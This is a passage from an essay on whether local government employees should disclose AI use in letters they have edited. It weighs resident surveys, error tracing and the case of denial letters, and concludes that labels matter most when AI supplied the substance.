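The hardest question for a disclosure rule is whether staff should label AI-generated text they have edited. Bellingham's IT director argued that an employee who reviews the text takes responsibility for it. If an employee has checked every claim in a letter and signed it, a label adds no information about its accuracy and may lead the reader to doubt true statements. The label also penalizes employees who follow the rule, since they lose trust that colleagues who ignore it keep.

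AI is also becoming part of ordinary office software, as Eureka and Fort Worth have recognized. If every letter with an AI-corrected comma needs a label, nearly every letter will have one. Residents then can't use the label to tell a letter with a corrected comma from one that ChatGPT wrote from three sentences of instructions.

The first argument for labels is that residents say they want them. PayIt's *AI transparency is key for local governments, residents say* reports that nearly 90 percent of residents think local governments should always disclose AI in digital services. PayIt sells such services, and respondents can agree with "always" without giving anything up, but readers in Prajod and colleagues' experiment also preferred the detailed label, even though it made them trust the article less. Since people assume that a person wrote an unlabeled message, not disclosing AI use leaves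 many of them with a false belief, and a government hasn't really earned trust that depends on that belief.

Labels can also help an office trace errors. Suppose a clerk discovers in May that a chatbot has been using last year's income limit for rental assistance. If the office has labeled the letters that AI helped write, she can pull those and correct them. Otherwise she has to reread every letter since January or wait for complaints. Labels are useful even when employees edit AI drafts and take responsibility for them. A colleague who improved a letter's tone may well have left the wrong limit in place, and even if she is willing to answer for the mistake, she can't correct it until someone finds it.

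Tracing, however, requires only a record in the office's files, so it doesn't justify a public label on every edited text. The objections to labels are convincing when AI has changed only grammar and tone, because a label would tell the resident almost nothing useful. They are much weaker when AI has supplied the substance, which is roughly where Eureka drew its line. A caseworker who asks Copilot to fix the commas in a denial letter doesn't need to tell the applicant. If Copilot drafted the reasons for the denial, she should tell him even if she has since reworded every sentence, because he will have to answer those reasons in his appeal.
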